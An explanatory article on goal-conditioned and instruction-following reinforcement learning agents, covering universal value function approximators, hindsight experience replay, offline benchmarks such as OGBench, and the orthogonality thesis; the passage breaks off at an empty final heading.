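# Goal-conditioned and instruction-following AI systems: one policy, many goals

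## What it means to give an AI system its goal while it runs

A goal-conditioned AI system receives its goal as an input while it runs, along with what it observes. The goal may be a picture of a tidy table, a formula that awards points, or a sentence such as "bring me the red cup". Developers train one network, and users can change its goal without retraining it. Robots that follow spoken commands work this way, as do chatbots and coding agents that act on typed requests. In an older and still common design, developers fix a single objective before training starts. A chess program trained this way to win has no input for giving it a different goal, such as losing.

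The difference matters to engineers because one network for a thousand goals is easier to maintain than a thousand networks. It is also relevant to the philosophical question of whether an AI system with any level of ability to achieve goals could have any goal.

### Rewards, policies and values

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. For a driverless taxi, the *state* is the situation at one moment, including where the taxi is, which way it faces and what the traffic is doing. An *action* is a move such as turning left or driving on. Each action leads to a new state, which depends partly on chance because a light may turn red. The *reward* is a number that scores each step, here 1 for arriving at the railway station and 0 for every other step.

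The agent's objective is to collect as much reward as possible over the whole trip, and a *discount* factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. With γ = 0.9, arriving on the next move is worth 1, and arriving on the fourth move is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73. A detour therefore reduces the total even though no step carries a penalty.

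The *policy* π is the rule that turns a state into an action, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network. The *value function* V(s) estimates the discounted reward the taxi can expect from state s if it keeps following its policy. It is high one street away from the station and low on the far side of the river.

### The goal as an input

Nothing in this taxi's input identifies the station as its destination. The developers wrote the reward function, used it to train the policy and then installed the policy in the car. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) point out in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that an agent in the traditional setting receives rewards for its steps but has no access to the function that produces them. Whatever the network has learned about the station is stored in its weights, mixed with what it has learned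 about lights and one-way streets. The taxi has no input that would let a passenger choose the hospital instead.

The essay *orthogonality is expensive* contrasts this kind of agent with a planner built from separate parts: a model that predicts the result of each action, a search procedure, and a reward function that ranks the predicted results. Anyone can swap the planner's reward function without changing the other parts. In a network that maps states directly to actions, training has built the reward into the policy, and a policy learned for one reward may be very bad for another.

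A goal-conditioned policy, written π(a | s, g), gives the probability of action a in state s when the goal is g. Like the station taxi, it responds directly, but it also takes the goal as an input. A value function can take the same extra input and become V(s, g), as in *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015).

Goals commonly come in three formats. One is a *target state*, such as a pin on the map or a photograph of the place to reach. Another is a *reward function*, such as minus one point for each minute and minus five for each toll, which can express a trade-off that no single destination can. The third is a *sentence*, such as "to the station, but not over the bridge". Colas and colleagues treat all three as constraints on one or more states, and the agent tries to satisfy those constraints. They can be strict, as with exact coordinates, or loose,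 as with an instruction to find a red or wooden object.

In one formal definition, a goal consists of a compact representation, which the policy reads, and a function that measures whether the agent has achieved the goal. In practice, the function may not match the representation. If the goal is a pin on a map, the function can simply measure distance. If the goal is a sentence, someone has to decide what counts as compliance, and a poor check can reward a taxi for trips that no passenger asked for.

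Colas and colleagues also separate a goal from a *task*. A task is the whole problem, including the available actions, the starting states and how the world responds. A new goal changes only the reward. If the passenger asks for the hospital, the streets stay the same. Snow changes the task even when the destination stays the same, because the same steering moves the taxi differently. A fair comparison between goals has to hold the weather fixed, since a failed trip to the hospital in snow may show only that the taxi cannot drive on ice.

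### What the training average hides

Training needs one number to increase, and with many goals that number is normally an average. Let p(g) be the goal distribution, meaning how often each goal appears in training, and let V_g(π) be the discounted reward that policy π can expect, from the usual starting states, when its goal is g. The objective is then

J(π) = E over g from p(g) of V_g(π) = Σ p(g) · V_g(π),

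where the sum runs over all goals. Each goal counts in proportion to its frequency.

Suppose that success earns 1, failure earns 0 and there is no discounting, so V_g is the success rate. If trips to the airport make up 1% of training and the taxi's success rate on them falls from 90% to 40%, the average drops by 0.01 × 50, or half a percentage point. A change to the network that caused this drop but raised the success rate on all other trips by 0.51 points would slightly increase J, so optimising J alone would favour it. A held-out goal, which developers use only for testing, has a share of zero in training and adds nothing to J. Any skill the taxi shows on that goal has carried over from training on other goals.

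A system can therefore have an excellent average and still fail almost completely on rare goals. Treating all goals equally is an obvious remedy, but it isn't guaranteed to work. *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning* (Åström, Topp and Malec, 2025) studies agents that choose their own training goals and value them all equally, and reports that this lack of preference led to unstable performance. Even with equal practice on every goal, a system may end up better at some than others, because some take longer to learn.

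### The orthogonality thesis

People usually discuss how intelligence relates to goals in terms of the *orthogonality thesis*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, whereas an instrumental goal serves some further end. Bostrom's examples of possible final goals include counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay and maximising the number of paperclips.

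In this form, the thesis is that such agents are possible. Bostrom allows for exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version that excludes goals too complex for the agent to handle and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence.

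A stronger form of the thesis holds that making an agent pursue a goal adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving the goal. On this view, an agent that pursues paperclips for their own sake needs only the skill to work out how to make, say, a million of them. It doesn't need a convoluted design, and it doesn't have to overlook how pointless the paperclips are. Some goals are still very hard or impossible to achieve.

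*Orthogonality*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, a website that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, comes close to this stronger form and supports it with the example of a person paid to make tiny titanium cubes. Someone who badly needs money could become very good at making the cubes, however dull they are. The calculations this person uses to work out how to make them could, in a different mind, steer action directly, without payment. So a mind that makes cubes for their own sake is possible, and should be about as good at it.

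The argument starts from competence at goals set by someone else, so systems like those described here count as evidence. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung appeals to reinforcement learning in general. He argues that developers can train a system to excel at more or less any reward function, including foolish ones. For example, some video-game agents collect points by moving in circles indefinitely. He concedes that rewards must not be too sparse, and he leaves open whether the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems could come from an equally wide variety of rewards.

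Dung's examples show that different training runs can produce agents with different objectives. *orthogonality is expensive* calls this orthogonality in design, and distinguishes it from orthogonality at runtime, where a single agent can switch between arbitrary goals while operating. Goal-conditioned policies are attempts at the runtime kind. They are also relevant to Armstrong's argument that anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must hold that nobody can repurpose a superintelligence's planning abilities, because users repurpose such a policy's more modest abilities with every request. Armstrong grants that the thesis would be trivially true of an agent with a separate, replaceable utility function (a formula that scores outcomes), and that neural networks do not have this structure. Experiments are needed to find out how far a trained network behaves as though it did.

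Such experiments do not establish the thesis, however. A taxi that drives to the hospital on request may not have acquired the hospital as a final goal. One could equally say that its only goal throughout was to carry out requests, and that the hospital was a means. The payment argument tries to answer this objection by reasoning about possible minds, but no measurement of the taxi settles the matter. A failed experiment also does little to refute the existence form, which needs only one possible agent for each goal, because a particular network's weakness at some goal does not rule out other designs. Uneven competence is a bigger problem for the stronger form. Some writers reject the separation of intelligence from goals altogether. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), for example, argues that evolved intelligence is inherently value-laden.

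### Three tests of interchangeability

To say that a system's goals are interchangeable can mean several things, and a system may satisfy one of them without the others.

A system passes the *behaviour test* if changing the supplied goal changes what it does. The test only works in situations where the goals call for different actions. On a street with a single exit, a taxi driver who ignores passengers takes the same route as one who obeys them. A system can also pass without achieving its goal, since a driver who turns towards the airport when asked and then gets lost has still responded to the request.

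A system passes the *retraining test* if it can take up a new goal without changing its weights. If a company trains a separate network for every destination, its system fails the test, even if each network drives perfectly.

The *competence test* asks whether the system is equally good at different goals once their difficulty is allowed for. Raw success rates cannot answer that. Imagine a policy that succeeds on 90% of attempts at goal A and 45% of attempts at goal B. The comparison needs a yardstick, and a natural one is the *specialist*, an agent that developers train for a single goal to find out how well an agent can achieve it. Here are two invented sets of specialist scores:

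| | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---|---|
| The shared policy | 90% | 45% |
| Specialists, first case | 95% | 50% |
| Specialists, second case | 95% | 90% |

If the shared policy scores 90% on goal A and 45% on goal B, those scores alone don't show whether the policy is weak on B or B is harder. If the specialists score 95% and 50%, B is harder, and the policy is five points behind on both goals. If they score 95% and 90%, the two goals are about equally achievable, and the policy is weak on B, where it scores half as high as the specialist.

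Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use a related formal measure. They assign a goal-conditioned policy a failure rate δ if its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible policy, for every goal up to a set level of complexity. If the specialists are the best possible policies, the shortfall on goal A is about 5% in both cases, while on goal B it is 10% in the first case and 50% in the second. Ratios therefore penalize shortfalls on difficult goals a little more than subtraction does. In the first case, the gap is five points on both goals, but as a share of the best possible success rate it is about twice as large on B.

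The bound that Richens and colleagues use must also hold for each goal separately, so the worst goal determines δ. If a policy matches the best possible performance on 99 goals but reaches half of it on the hundredth, its failure rate is 0.5. Its average performance, with all goals weighted equally, is still at most half a percentage point below the best possible.

Experimenters usually don't know the best possible policy, so a specialist only provides an estimate of it. A poorly trained specialist makes the goal look harder than it is and the shared policy look better than it is. If the specialist at 50% could have reached 90% with more practice, the first case was really the second. Even a carefully trained specialist can underestimate the best possible performance. A shared policy may outperform an airport specialist because it has learned some of the streets around the airport while driving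 to the hospital. It therefore makes sense to use the best score any agent has reached on the goal as the ceiling.

A real shortfall can still have more than one cause. The specialist trained on only one goal, while the shared policy may have been given that goal in 1% of its trips. Developers can check whether this rarity matters by retraining the shared policy with the weak goal in a larger share of trips. If the gap closes without new losses elsewhere, rarity was probably the cause. If the gap remains even with more practice and a larger network, that would be better evidence that this kind of system is inherently worse at that goal.

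## One value function for every destination in a maze

Small mazes are convenient for testing how well one system can serve many goals. A computer can work out the best route from every cell to every other cell, so experimenters know the best possible score for each goal without training a specialist to estimate it. The goal is usually a cell to reach, and the interesting cases are cells that were never goals in training.

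### From one table to a Horde

Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, presented an algorithm called DG-learning for goals that change while the agent is running, as they do for a delivery robot. The agent keeps a table of estimates DG(s, a, g). Each one is the number of steps it expects to need from state s to goal g if it takes action a first and acts as well as possible afterwards. To reach g, it picks the action with the smallest number. After each move from s to a new state s′, it corrects the table:

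DG(s, a, g) ← (1 − α) · DG(s, a, g) + α · (1 + min over a′ of DG(s′, a′, g)).

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one, which is one step plus the remaining distance from s′.

This correction is valid for every goal g, whichever one the agent was pursuing. A robot on its way to the kitchen can use the same step to improve its estimates for the office and the stairs. Kaelbling reports in *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains* that updating all goals at once let the agent learn to reach changing goals with about a tenth of the data that ordinary Q-learning needed. DG-learning adapts Q-learning, the standard algorithm, which estimates future reward instead of distance. Hindsight relabelling, a later technique, also uses experience from pursuing one goal to learn about another.

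The drawback is the size of the table, which has an entry for every combination of state, action and goal. A maze with 100 cells and four moves needs 100 × 100 × 4 = 40,000 entries, and one with 10,000 cells needs 400 million. Kaelbling reduced the number by dividing the map into regions, each with a landmark, and having the agent steer towards landmarks until it was close to its goal. This version learned faster at first but ended up performing slightly worse, partly because its routes had to follow the landmarks.

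In *Horde*, Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) had a physical robot learn about many goals at once. Horde is a large collection of small learners called demons, each with its own value function and reward. Some demons only make predictions, such as how soon the robot will hit a wall, and others learn policies. In one experiment the robot turned left, turned right or stopped at random for 100,000 time steps of about a tenth of a second each, while eight demons each learned to maximise the reading of a different sensor. All eight policies became nearly optimal, although the robot had not been following any of them. Learning about one policy from actions taken under another is called *off-policy* learning. When the robot instead practised a single goal by following the policy it was learning, it needed about 25,000 steps, so learning the eight goals separately would have taken roughly twice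 as long as learning them together.

The demons learned from the same experience, but each had its own weights, so a ninth goal would have required training a ninth demon. By the retraining test, a Horde can switch among the goals it was trained on but cannot pursue a new one.

### One network with two inputs

The universal value function approximator (UVFA) that Schaul and colleagues proposed replaces the collection with one function, V(s, g; θ), where θ is the network's weights, which are the same for every goal. An agent with a map can move to the neighbouring cell with the highest value for its current goal. An agent without a map can use the version Q(s, a, g; θ), which also takes an action as input and gives the value of each move directly.

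The simplest design joins the descriptions of the state and the goal and feeds them into one network. In the *two-stream* design, one network turns the state into a short list of numbers φ(s), called an *embedding*, and a second network turns the goal into an embedding ψ(g) of the same length. A simple function h then combines the two embeddings into a value. A common choice for h is the dot product, which multiplies the lists item by item and adds up the results. Schaul and colleagues noted in a presentation of the work that the two-stream design performed better.

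If goals are states, the two streams can also share their first layers, so that what those layers learn about a cell as a starting point can be used when the cell is a goal. In a maze where every route is equally long in both directions, a single network can serve as both streams.

### Filling in a missing value

A corridor of four cells shows how such a network can give the right value for a combination it has never met. Let the value of a goal be 0.9 to the power of its distance, so that a goal one cell away is worth 0.9 and a goal two cells away is worth 0.81. Suppose that the agent knows three of these four values:

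| | Goal 3 | Goal 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Start 1 | 0.81 | unknown |
| Start 2 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

In the first column, the value for start 1 is 0.81 / 0.9 = 0.9 times the value for start 2, because start 1 is one cell further from the goal. If the same ratio holds in the second column, the missing value is 0.81 × 0.81 / 0.9 = 0.729. This is correct, since cell 4 is three steps from cell 1 and 0.9³ = 0.729.

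This calculation is the simplest kind of *matrix factorisation*. It assigns one number to each row and each column, and treats each entry as the product of its row's number and its column's number. Here, start 1 can have 0.9 and start 2 can have 1, while goal 3 has 0.9 and goal 4 has 0.81. The missing entry, for start 1 and goal 4, is then 0.9 × 0.81.

One number per cell works here only because both goals lie to the right of both starts. Starts 1 and 3 are equally good for reaching goal 2, since each is one cell away. With one number per cell, they would also have equal values for goal 4, so start 1 would get 0.9 instead of 0.729. A second number per cell can help by recording which side a cell is on. For the full table of four starts and four goals, an exact factorisation needs four numbers per cell, and fewer numbers give an approximation.

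Schaul and colleagues found that an agent can act well with fairly rough value estimates. In a classic maze of four connected rooms, as they lengthened the lists of numbers, the agent's choices became optimal well before the values stopped improving. An agent only needs to know which neighbouring cell is best, so if the true values of two cells are 0.81 and 0.729, estimates of 0.75 and 0.70 still send it the right way. With three numbers per cell, one seemed to separate the corners from the interior, and the other two together seemed to identify the room.

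Training has two stages. The first arranges the known values in a table, with a row for each state and a column for each goal, and factorises the table to give each row and column an embedding. The second trains φ to produce the row embeddings from descriptions of the states, and ψ to produce the column embeddings from descriptions of the goals. Factorisation alone cannot handle a goal that was not in the table, but ψ can produce an embedding for it from its description. In a maze with two rooms, this procedure was about ten times faster than training the whole network directly on the values, and the presentation by Schaul and colleagues gives a range of 10 to 100 times.

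### Goals between and beyond the training goals

Schaul and colleagues scored the results by *policy quality*, the discounted reward the agent collected, averaged over all starting states and rescaled so that optimal behaviour scores 100% and random movement scores 0%. In the next two experiments, they gave the network correct values for the training goals, so these experiments test how well it generalises, not whether it can learn the values by trial and error.

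The first of these experiments tested interpolation in Lava World, a grid maze in which touching a lava block is fatal. The maze was a single room of seven by seven cells, and the network received the current state and the goal as grids of pixels. Schaul and colleagues picked half of the possible states at random as training goals and tested the network on the other half. With embeddings of only seven numbers, the network's values for the new goals were useful for choosing actions.

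The second experiment tested extrapolation in the four-room maze, with all the training goals in three rooms and all the test goals in the fourth. Policy quality on the test goals was 24%, give or take 8 points. Schaul and colleagues describe the resulting policy as likely to reach those goals. It was clearly better than random movement, but it closed only about a quarter of the gap between random movement and the best possible policy. Because the scores are rescaled, the fourth room being further away doesn't explain the shortfall.

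Much of the difference comes from where the training goals were. In open floor, a cell has four neighbours. If half of all cells are training goals, the chance that none of the four is a training goal is about 1 in 16, so nearly every test goal in the interpolation experiment was next to a training goal. A network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, and neighbouring goals usually do have similar values. In the fourth room, most test goals had no training goal nearby, and the network had no examples of how values change as the goal moves around inside that room.

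Even the 24% depended on the network having trained on cells in the fourth room as starting states. Because the two streams shared features, some of what it had learned about leaving the room could carry over to entering it. An agent that had never encountered the fourth room would have had nothing to transfer. In the corridor, if cell 4 has never been a goal, the table has no column for it, but it may still have a row for cell 4 as a start. A design that treats both directions as equal can then use the value of going from 4 to 1, which is 0.729, as the value of going from 1 to 4. This inference would be wrong if the corridor had a one-way door.

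Interpolation has limits too. Two cells on opposite sides of a wall have nearly the same coordinates but may be a long walk apart, so a network that gives them similar values will send the agent to the wrong side. In *Many-Goals Reinforcement Learning* (Veeriah, Oh and Singh, 2018), the goals were 5,728 images of a world with two rooms, a door that opens with a switch, and a block that the agent can push. The agent had to make the scene match the goal image exactly. When one network could train on all the images, it learned to reach every goal after about 3 million steps. When the researchers kept a random set of images out of training, it reached 60% of those goals. Impossible goals are unlikely to explain the other 40%, since the network could reach every goal with practice. A small change in the image may require a very different plan, such as pushing the block from the other side.

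### Learning from rewards

In practice, an agent has to estimate the correct values from its own moves and rewards. One option is to train a Horde first and use its estimates to fill the table. Schaul and colleagues did this in Ms Pacman, an arcade game in which the player eats pellets in a maze. They treated each pellet's screen coordinates as a separate goal. They trained 150 demons on images of the game, used 29 of them to train a UVFA, and compared its predictions for five other pellets with the estimates from the demons trained for those pellets.

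The UVFA's value maps resembled those of the demons, which served as the specialists here. But the comparison was mainly visual, and five pellets is a small sample. Schaul and colleagues call the resulting policies "decent", based on preliminary checks for which they give no numbers. The experiment supports the claim that a few value functions can predict others, but it doesn't measure how well the agent would play.

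The other option is to skip the Horde and train the network directly with a version of Q-learning that includes the goal:

Q(s, a, g) ← α · (r_g + γ_g · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′, g)) + (1 − α) · Q(s, a, g).

The reward r_g is 1 if the move reaches g and 0 otherwise. The discount γ_g becomes 0 at the goal, because nothing after that point counts. Kaelbling applied the same correction to her table, except that she used step counts instead of rewards. As in her method, the agent can apply the correction to any goal after any move.

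With a network, however, the procedure can become unstable. The network is trained to match a target that is partly its own estimate for the next state. A correction to a table changes only one entry, but a network produces all its values from the same weights, so a correction for one goal also changes the estimates for other states and goals. Later corrections rely on some of those estimates, so an error can feed back into itself and grow.

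Smaller learning rates sometimes prevent this, but they also slow learning. Schaul and colleagues also replaced the dot product with h = γ^d, where d is the straight-line distance between the two embeddings. Its value always lies between 0 and 1, as it should when the only reward is 1 for arriving. The function suits the corridor especially well, because placing the four cells at equal intervals along a line reproduces the entire table with one number per cell. It is less general than the dot product and cannot represent the negative values that penalties can produce.

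They used this function in a Lava World with two rooms of ten by ten cells and trained the network on only some of the possible pairs of state and goal. The network did not reach 100% policy quality, but it generalised well as long as training covered about a quarter of the pairs. This is weaker evidence of generalisation to new goals than it may seem, because a goal missing from one pair could still appear in training with other starting states, as goal 4 did in the corridor.

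When a UVFA generalises poorly to new goals, a little further training may be enough to fix this. In a Lava World with three rooms, Schaul and colleagues continued to train an existing UVFA on goals it had not been trained on before. It performed well after about 1,000 samples, whereas an identical network trained from scratch needed about 100,000, which shows that much of what the first network had learned applied to the new goals. The system still fails the retraining test here because its weights changed, but the result suggests that a lack of training can explain poor scores on an unfamiliar goal.

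### Combining interpolation with known policies

A UVFA estimates the values for a new goal from its values for similar goals. Another approach evaluates how well each of the agent's existing policies would serve the new goal. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) combines the two.

Here, each goal is a reward function built from *features*, which are events such as picking up a hat or a ball. A list of weights w specifies how much each event is worth. For each policy, the agent learns its *successor features*, the discounted number of times it can expect each event under that policy. Suppose the agent can expect 4 hats and 1 ball from a hat-collecting policy, and 1 hat and 3 balls from a ball-collecting policy. If a new goal awards one point per hat and deducts one per ball, the first policy is worth 4 − 1 = 3 and the second 1 − 3 = −2. The agent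 can calculate this without trying either policy on the new goal. At each step, it then chooses the action with the highest value under any of its known policies. If its estimates are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as the best of those policies.

Reusing known policies also has a weakness, which Borsa and colleagues illustrate with a traveller in a new city. The traveller knows how to get the best coffee and how to get the best food, and one day wants both. It might be worth spending time looking for a place that serves both, but neither known policy includes that search, so the traveller can't discover such a place by combining them.

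A universal successor features approximator (USFA) therefore takes a description of a policy as an extra input. The agent can use it to evaluate policies for goals it trained on, a policy for the new goal, or both. Evaluating only the new goal's policy amounts to using a UVFA. The upper bound on the agent's error has one part that grows with the distance between the new goal and the nearest goal whose policy it evaluates, and another that grows with the errors in the successor features. Including the new goal's policy reduces that distance to zero but may add a large error, since the network must estimate the features of a policy for an unfamiliar goal.

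Both parts mattered in a simulated 3D room containing televisions, balls, hats and balloons. Borsa and colleagues trained agents on four goals, each rewarding one type of object, and tested them without further training on new mixtures, some with penalties for certain objects. All the agents generalised fairly well, even though none had experienced a penalty in training. The USFAs clearly outperformed ordinary UVFAs. But adding the new goal's own policy to the four known ones sometimes made the results worse, especially when there were penalties. Borsa and colleagues think errors in the estimated features were the likely cause. When they trained the network on a wider range of policies, with the same four training goals, the new goal's own policy did almost as well by itself as the four known policies.

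The USFA agents could recognise the relevant events from the start because the researchers had chosen the features. Forward-backward representations, a later method, learn a comparable description of possible rewards from experience.

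## Agents trained to reach any state

In several of the maze experiments, Schaul and colleagues gave their network the correct values for its training goals. An agent that learns those values by trial and error must reach its goals at least occasionally to have any successes to learn from. When any state can be a goal, accidental successes may be extremely rare.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski et al., 2017) illustrates the problem with a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit. The starting row and the target row are random, an episode lasts n steps, and the agent loses a point for each step on which the row doesn't match the target. Anyone who knows the rules can solve the puzzle by flipping the bits that differ.

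An untrained agent flips bits at random. The target is equally likely to be any of the 2ⁿ possible rows, so the agent's final row matches it with probability 2⁻ⁿ, or about 1 in 1,000 for 10 bits and 1 in a trillion for 40. Even counting the rows it passes through on the way, the agent succeeds at most about once in 27 billion episodes with 40 bits. Until the first success, every reward is −1, so the rewards don't distinguish good flips from bad ones.

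Rewards like this, which are the same almost everywhere, are called *sparse*. Encouraging the agent to explore doesn't solve the problem, because there are too many rows to visit. A *shaped* reward gives credit for partial progress, for example by making the penalty smaller when fewer bits are wrong. That works for this puzzle, but somebody has to know in advance what counts as progress.

### Turning failures into successes

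Hindsight relabelling uses the fact that a failed attempt at one goal is a successful attempt at another. Suppose that a row of three bits starts at 000, the goal is 111, and the agent flips the first bit, then the second, then the first again:

| Action | New row | Reward for goal 111 | Reward for goal 010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip bit 1 | 100 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip bit 2 | 110 | −1 | −1 |
| Flip bit 1 | 010 | −1 | 0 |

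The agent failed to reach 111 but did reach 010. The algorithm therefore stores each move twice, once with the original goal and reward, and once with 010 as the goal and a recalculated reward. It then trains the network on random samples from this memory. The last line of the table now gives an example of success, in which flipping bit 1 turns 110 into the goal, 010. A single flip would have been enough to reach 010 from the start, but because Q-learning is off-policy, the agent doesn't have to copy the longer route it took.

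Relabelling is valid because the goal influenced which bits the agent flipped, but not what the flips did. For the same reason, Kaelbling's agent could update its estimates for every goal after every move. With 50 bits there are about a quadrillion goals, so updating all of them is impossible, and relabelling uses only a few that the agent is known to have reached. The method needs a way to find, for any state, a goal that the state satisfies. This is trivial if goals are states, but if they are sentences, a person or a program has to describe what the agent did.

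A standard deep Q-learning agent solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits without relabelling, but easily solved it up to 50 bits with relabelling. At 50 bits, the agent could have practised only a tiny fraction of the possible targets, so it must have learned a rule that carries over to new ones.

Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box to a target, to slide a puck to a target beyond its reach, and to pick up a box and hold it in the air. The only feedback was whether the object was close enough to the target. The agent learned none of these tasks without relabelling, but with it learned pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly. Sliding required a more careful choice of new goals. The best version relabelled each move with four or eight states the agent reached later in the same episode. The shaped rewards they tried, based on the distance to the target,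 failed on all three tasks. In some runs, the agent learned not to touch the box, since moving it the wrong way lowered its reward.

They then ran the pick-and-place policy on a physical robot, where it succeeded in two of five trials. After they retrained it with random errors added to the observations, it succeeded in all five.

### Practising many goals to reach one

Relabelling is also useful when only one goal matters. Andrychowicz and colleagues repeated the robot experiments with the same target in every episode, and the agent with relabelling did much better than the one without. Learning was faster still when the target varied between episodes, so they recommend training on many goals even if the user cares about only one.

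A likely reason is that an agent working on easy goals learns skills that hard goals require. At first, the researchers could train the pick-and-place policy only by starting half of the episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found that this was unnecessary if some targets were on the table instead of in the air. An agent can push the box to a target on the table, and it learns to control the box by doing so.

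This result is a practical reason not to treat a specialist's score as the best possible score on a goal. It also shows that goals don't always compete for a network's capacity, though it doesn't settle the theoretical question of what an agent must give up to cover every possible goal. The evidence comes from only three tasks and concerns how fast an agent learns, not how well it can eventually perform.

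### Learning from recordings

A robot that learns by trial and error can damage itself and its surroundings. In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent instead learns from a fixed set of recorded movements, without trying anything out during training. Hindsight relabelling suits this setting because any state in a recording can serve as a goal for the states before it, so the recordings need no rewards or labels.

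*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) provides a standard set of tests for such agents, with eight types of simulated environment and 85 datasets. In the mazes, the agent controls a point, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid with 21 joints. In another environment, the ant dribbles a football. A robot arm stacks cubes, operates a drawer and a window with locks, and solves a puzzle in which pressing a button changes the colour of that button and its neighbours. The last environment is a drawing program with materials such as sand and fire.

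Each task has five test goals, and the main score is the average success rate across them. Like the training average, this score can fail to show a complete failure on one goal.

Some averages suggest that success varies widely between goals. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, retrained several of the benchmark's algorithms. On the large point maze, five separately trained copies of one agent all averaged 40%, with no measurable spread. If the copies had reached each goal about 40% of the time, chance would have produced some variation. The simplest explanation is that every copy always reached the same two goals and never reached the other three.

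### Distance, missing connections and poor data

HIQL, one of the strongest algorithms that Park and colleagues tested, splits the policy into two levels. The upper level picks a subgoal on the way to the final goal, and the lower level chooses the movements that lead to the subgoal. Its average success rates in the mazes were:

| Body and recordings | Medium maze | Large maze | Giant maze |
|---|---|---|---|
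| Ant, long routes | 96% | 91% | 65% |
| Ant, short pieces | 94% | 67% | 2% |
| Humanoid, long routes | 89% | 49% | 12% |
| Humanoid, short pieces | 88% | 28% | 3% |

The table shows what makes goals difficult, but it doesn't compare goals for a single policy, because each figure comes from policies trained for that maze and type of recording.

One cause is distance. With a discount of 0.99 and a reward of 1 for arriving, being 9 steps from the goal instead of 10 raises the value by about 0.009, while being 499 steps away instead of 500 raises it by about 0.00007. A network's errors can easily be larger than that, so far from the goal its value estimates may no longer distinguish a step forward from a step back. In the giant maze, the longest route takes the humanoid about 3,000 steps.

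Distance is only part of the explanation. With equally large datasets, the best algorithm solved 95% of the button puzzles on a three-by-three grid but only 26% on a four-by-four grid, even though the hardest goal takes nine presses on the smaller grid and seven on the larger. The larger grid has 65,536 colour patterns (not all of which the agent can produce), compared with 512 on the smaller one, so a test goal is less likely to resemble anything in the recordings.

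The second cause is that the recordings may contain every part of a route but never the whole route. Suppose one recording goes from the entrance to a junction, and another goes from the junction to the exit. An agent that only imitates recordings has no example of going from the entrance to the exit. An agent with a value function can learn that the entrance is close to the junction and the junction is close to the exit, and then join the two pieces, which is known as *stitching*. In the "short pieces" rows of the table, no recording covers more than four cells of the maze, and the agent may have to join up to eight recordings. For the ant in the giant maze, the two datasets contain the same number of recorded moves, but success falls from 65% to 2%.

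The type of value function affects how well an agent learns from short pieces of recordings. HIQL estimates the value of the best behaviour that the recordings make possible, and its score in the large ant maze drops from 91% to 67% when it has only short pieces. Contrastive RL estimates the value of the behaviour actually recorded, and its score drops from 83% to 11%.

The third cause is a lack of good examples, particularly near the goal. When the recordings were of random wandering, HIQL reached only 4% of the goals in the large ant maze, despite having five times as much data. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Wibault, Goldie and colleagues, 2026) explains why more data may not help. Offline algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded actions, because estimates for other actions are unreliable. If all the recorded actions in some part of the maze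 are poor, the policy has no good actions to stay close to.

Wibault and colleagues address this by describing subtasks relative to the agent. Unlike "go to corner A", the subtask "go to the corner directly ahead" applies at every corner, so good examples from elsewhere in the maze can make up for poor ones near the goal. They report that when the agent has many joints or objects to control, this method outperforms both single-level policies and policies whose subtasks refer to fixed places.

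Two other recent methods shorten the distance over which the agent must plan. Choi, Lee and Seo (2026), in *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, point out that an agent with a single subgoal will follow it even when it is bad. Their network produces a series of subgoals, from the furthest from the agent to the nearest, and then an action. The final goal remains an input throughout, so a bad subgoal need not determine the action. In *Effect-Driven Skill Abstractions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kilic, Drexel and colleagues (2026) group short sequences of actions by the change they produce, such as moving the body to the left, and train the policy to choose among these groups. Both methods improved on earlier ones in most of the navigation and manipulation tests.

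### Paths that worked by luck

Stitching can also produce routes that don't work. One OGBench maze contains black holes that send the agent to one of three exits at random, and one of the exits is a dead end. In some recordings, an agent enters a black hole and comes out near the goal. An algorithm that looks for the best recorded outcome may treat this as a reliable shortcut.

Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026) call such a route a *path mirage* in *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*. When they planned routes with ordinary learned values, some led through a black hole and succeeded only about 33% of the time. In these cases, the policy responds to its goal and plans how to reach it, but the plan depends on luck.

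Their method first looks for places where the recordings show very different things happening next, and uses them as landmarks on a map. For each route it considers through a landmark, the planner checks every outcome that might follow, and drops the connection if any of them leads somewhere from which the agent can't reach the goal. It does this separately for each goal, because the same black hole can be acceptable for one goal and too risky for another.

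In the ant maze with black holes, this raised average success from 42% for HIQL to 90% with long recordings, and from 36% to 92% with short ones. It also largely solved the other problems. In the giant maze with short pieces, both the new method and an earlier map-based planner called GAS reached 88%, compared with 2% for HIQL. In the large maze with recordings of random wandering, the new method reached 97% and GAS 94%, compared with 4% for HIQL.

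The new method was given the same goals and recordings as HIQL, so the recordings must have contained enough information to reach most of the goals, and HIQL had failed to use it. The figures somewhat overstate the new method's performance, since Bae and colleagues report its best configuration after a search over settings.

### What a target state cannot leave out

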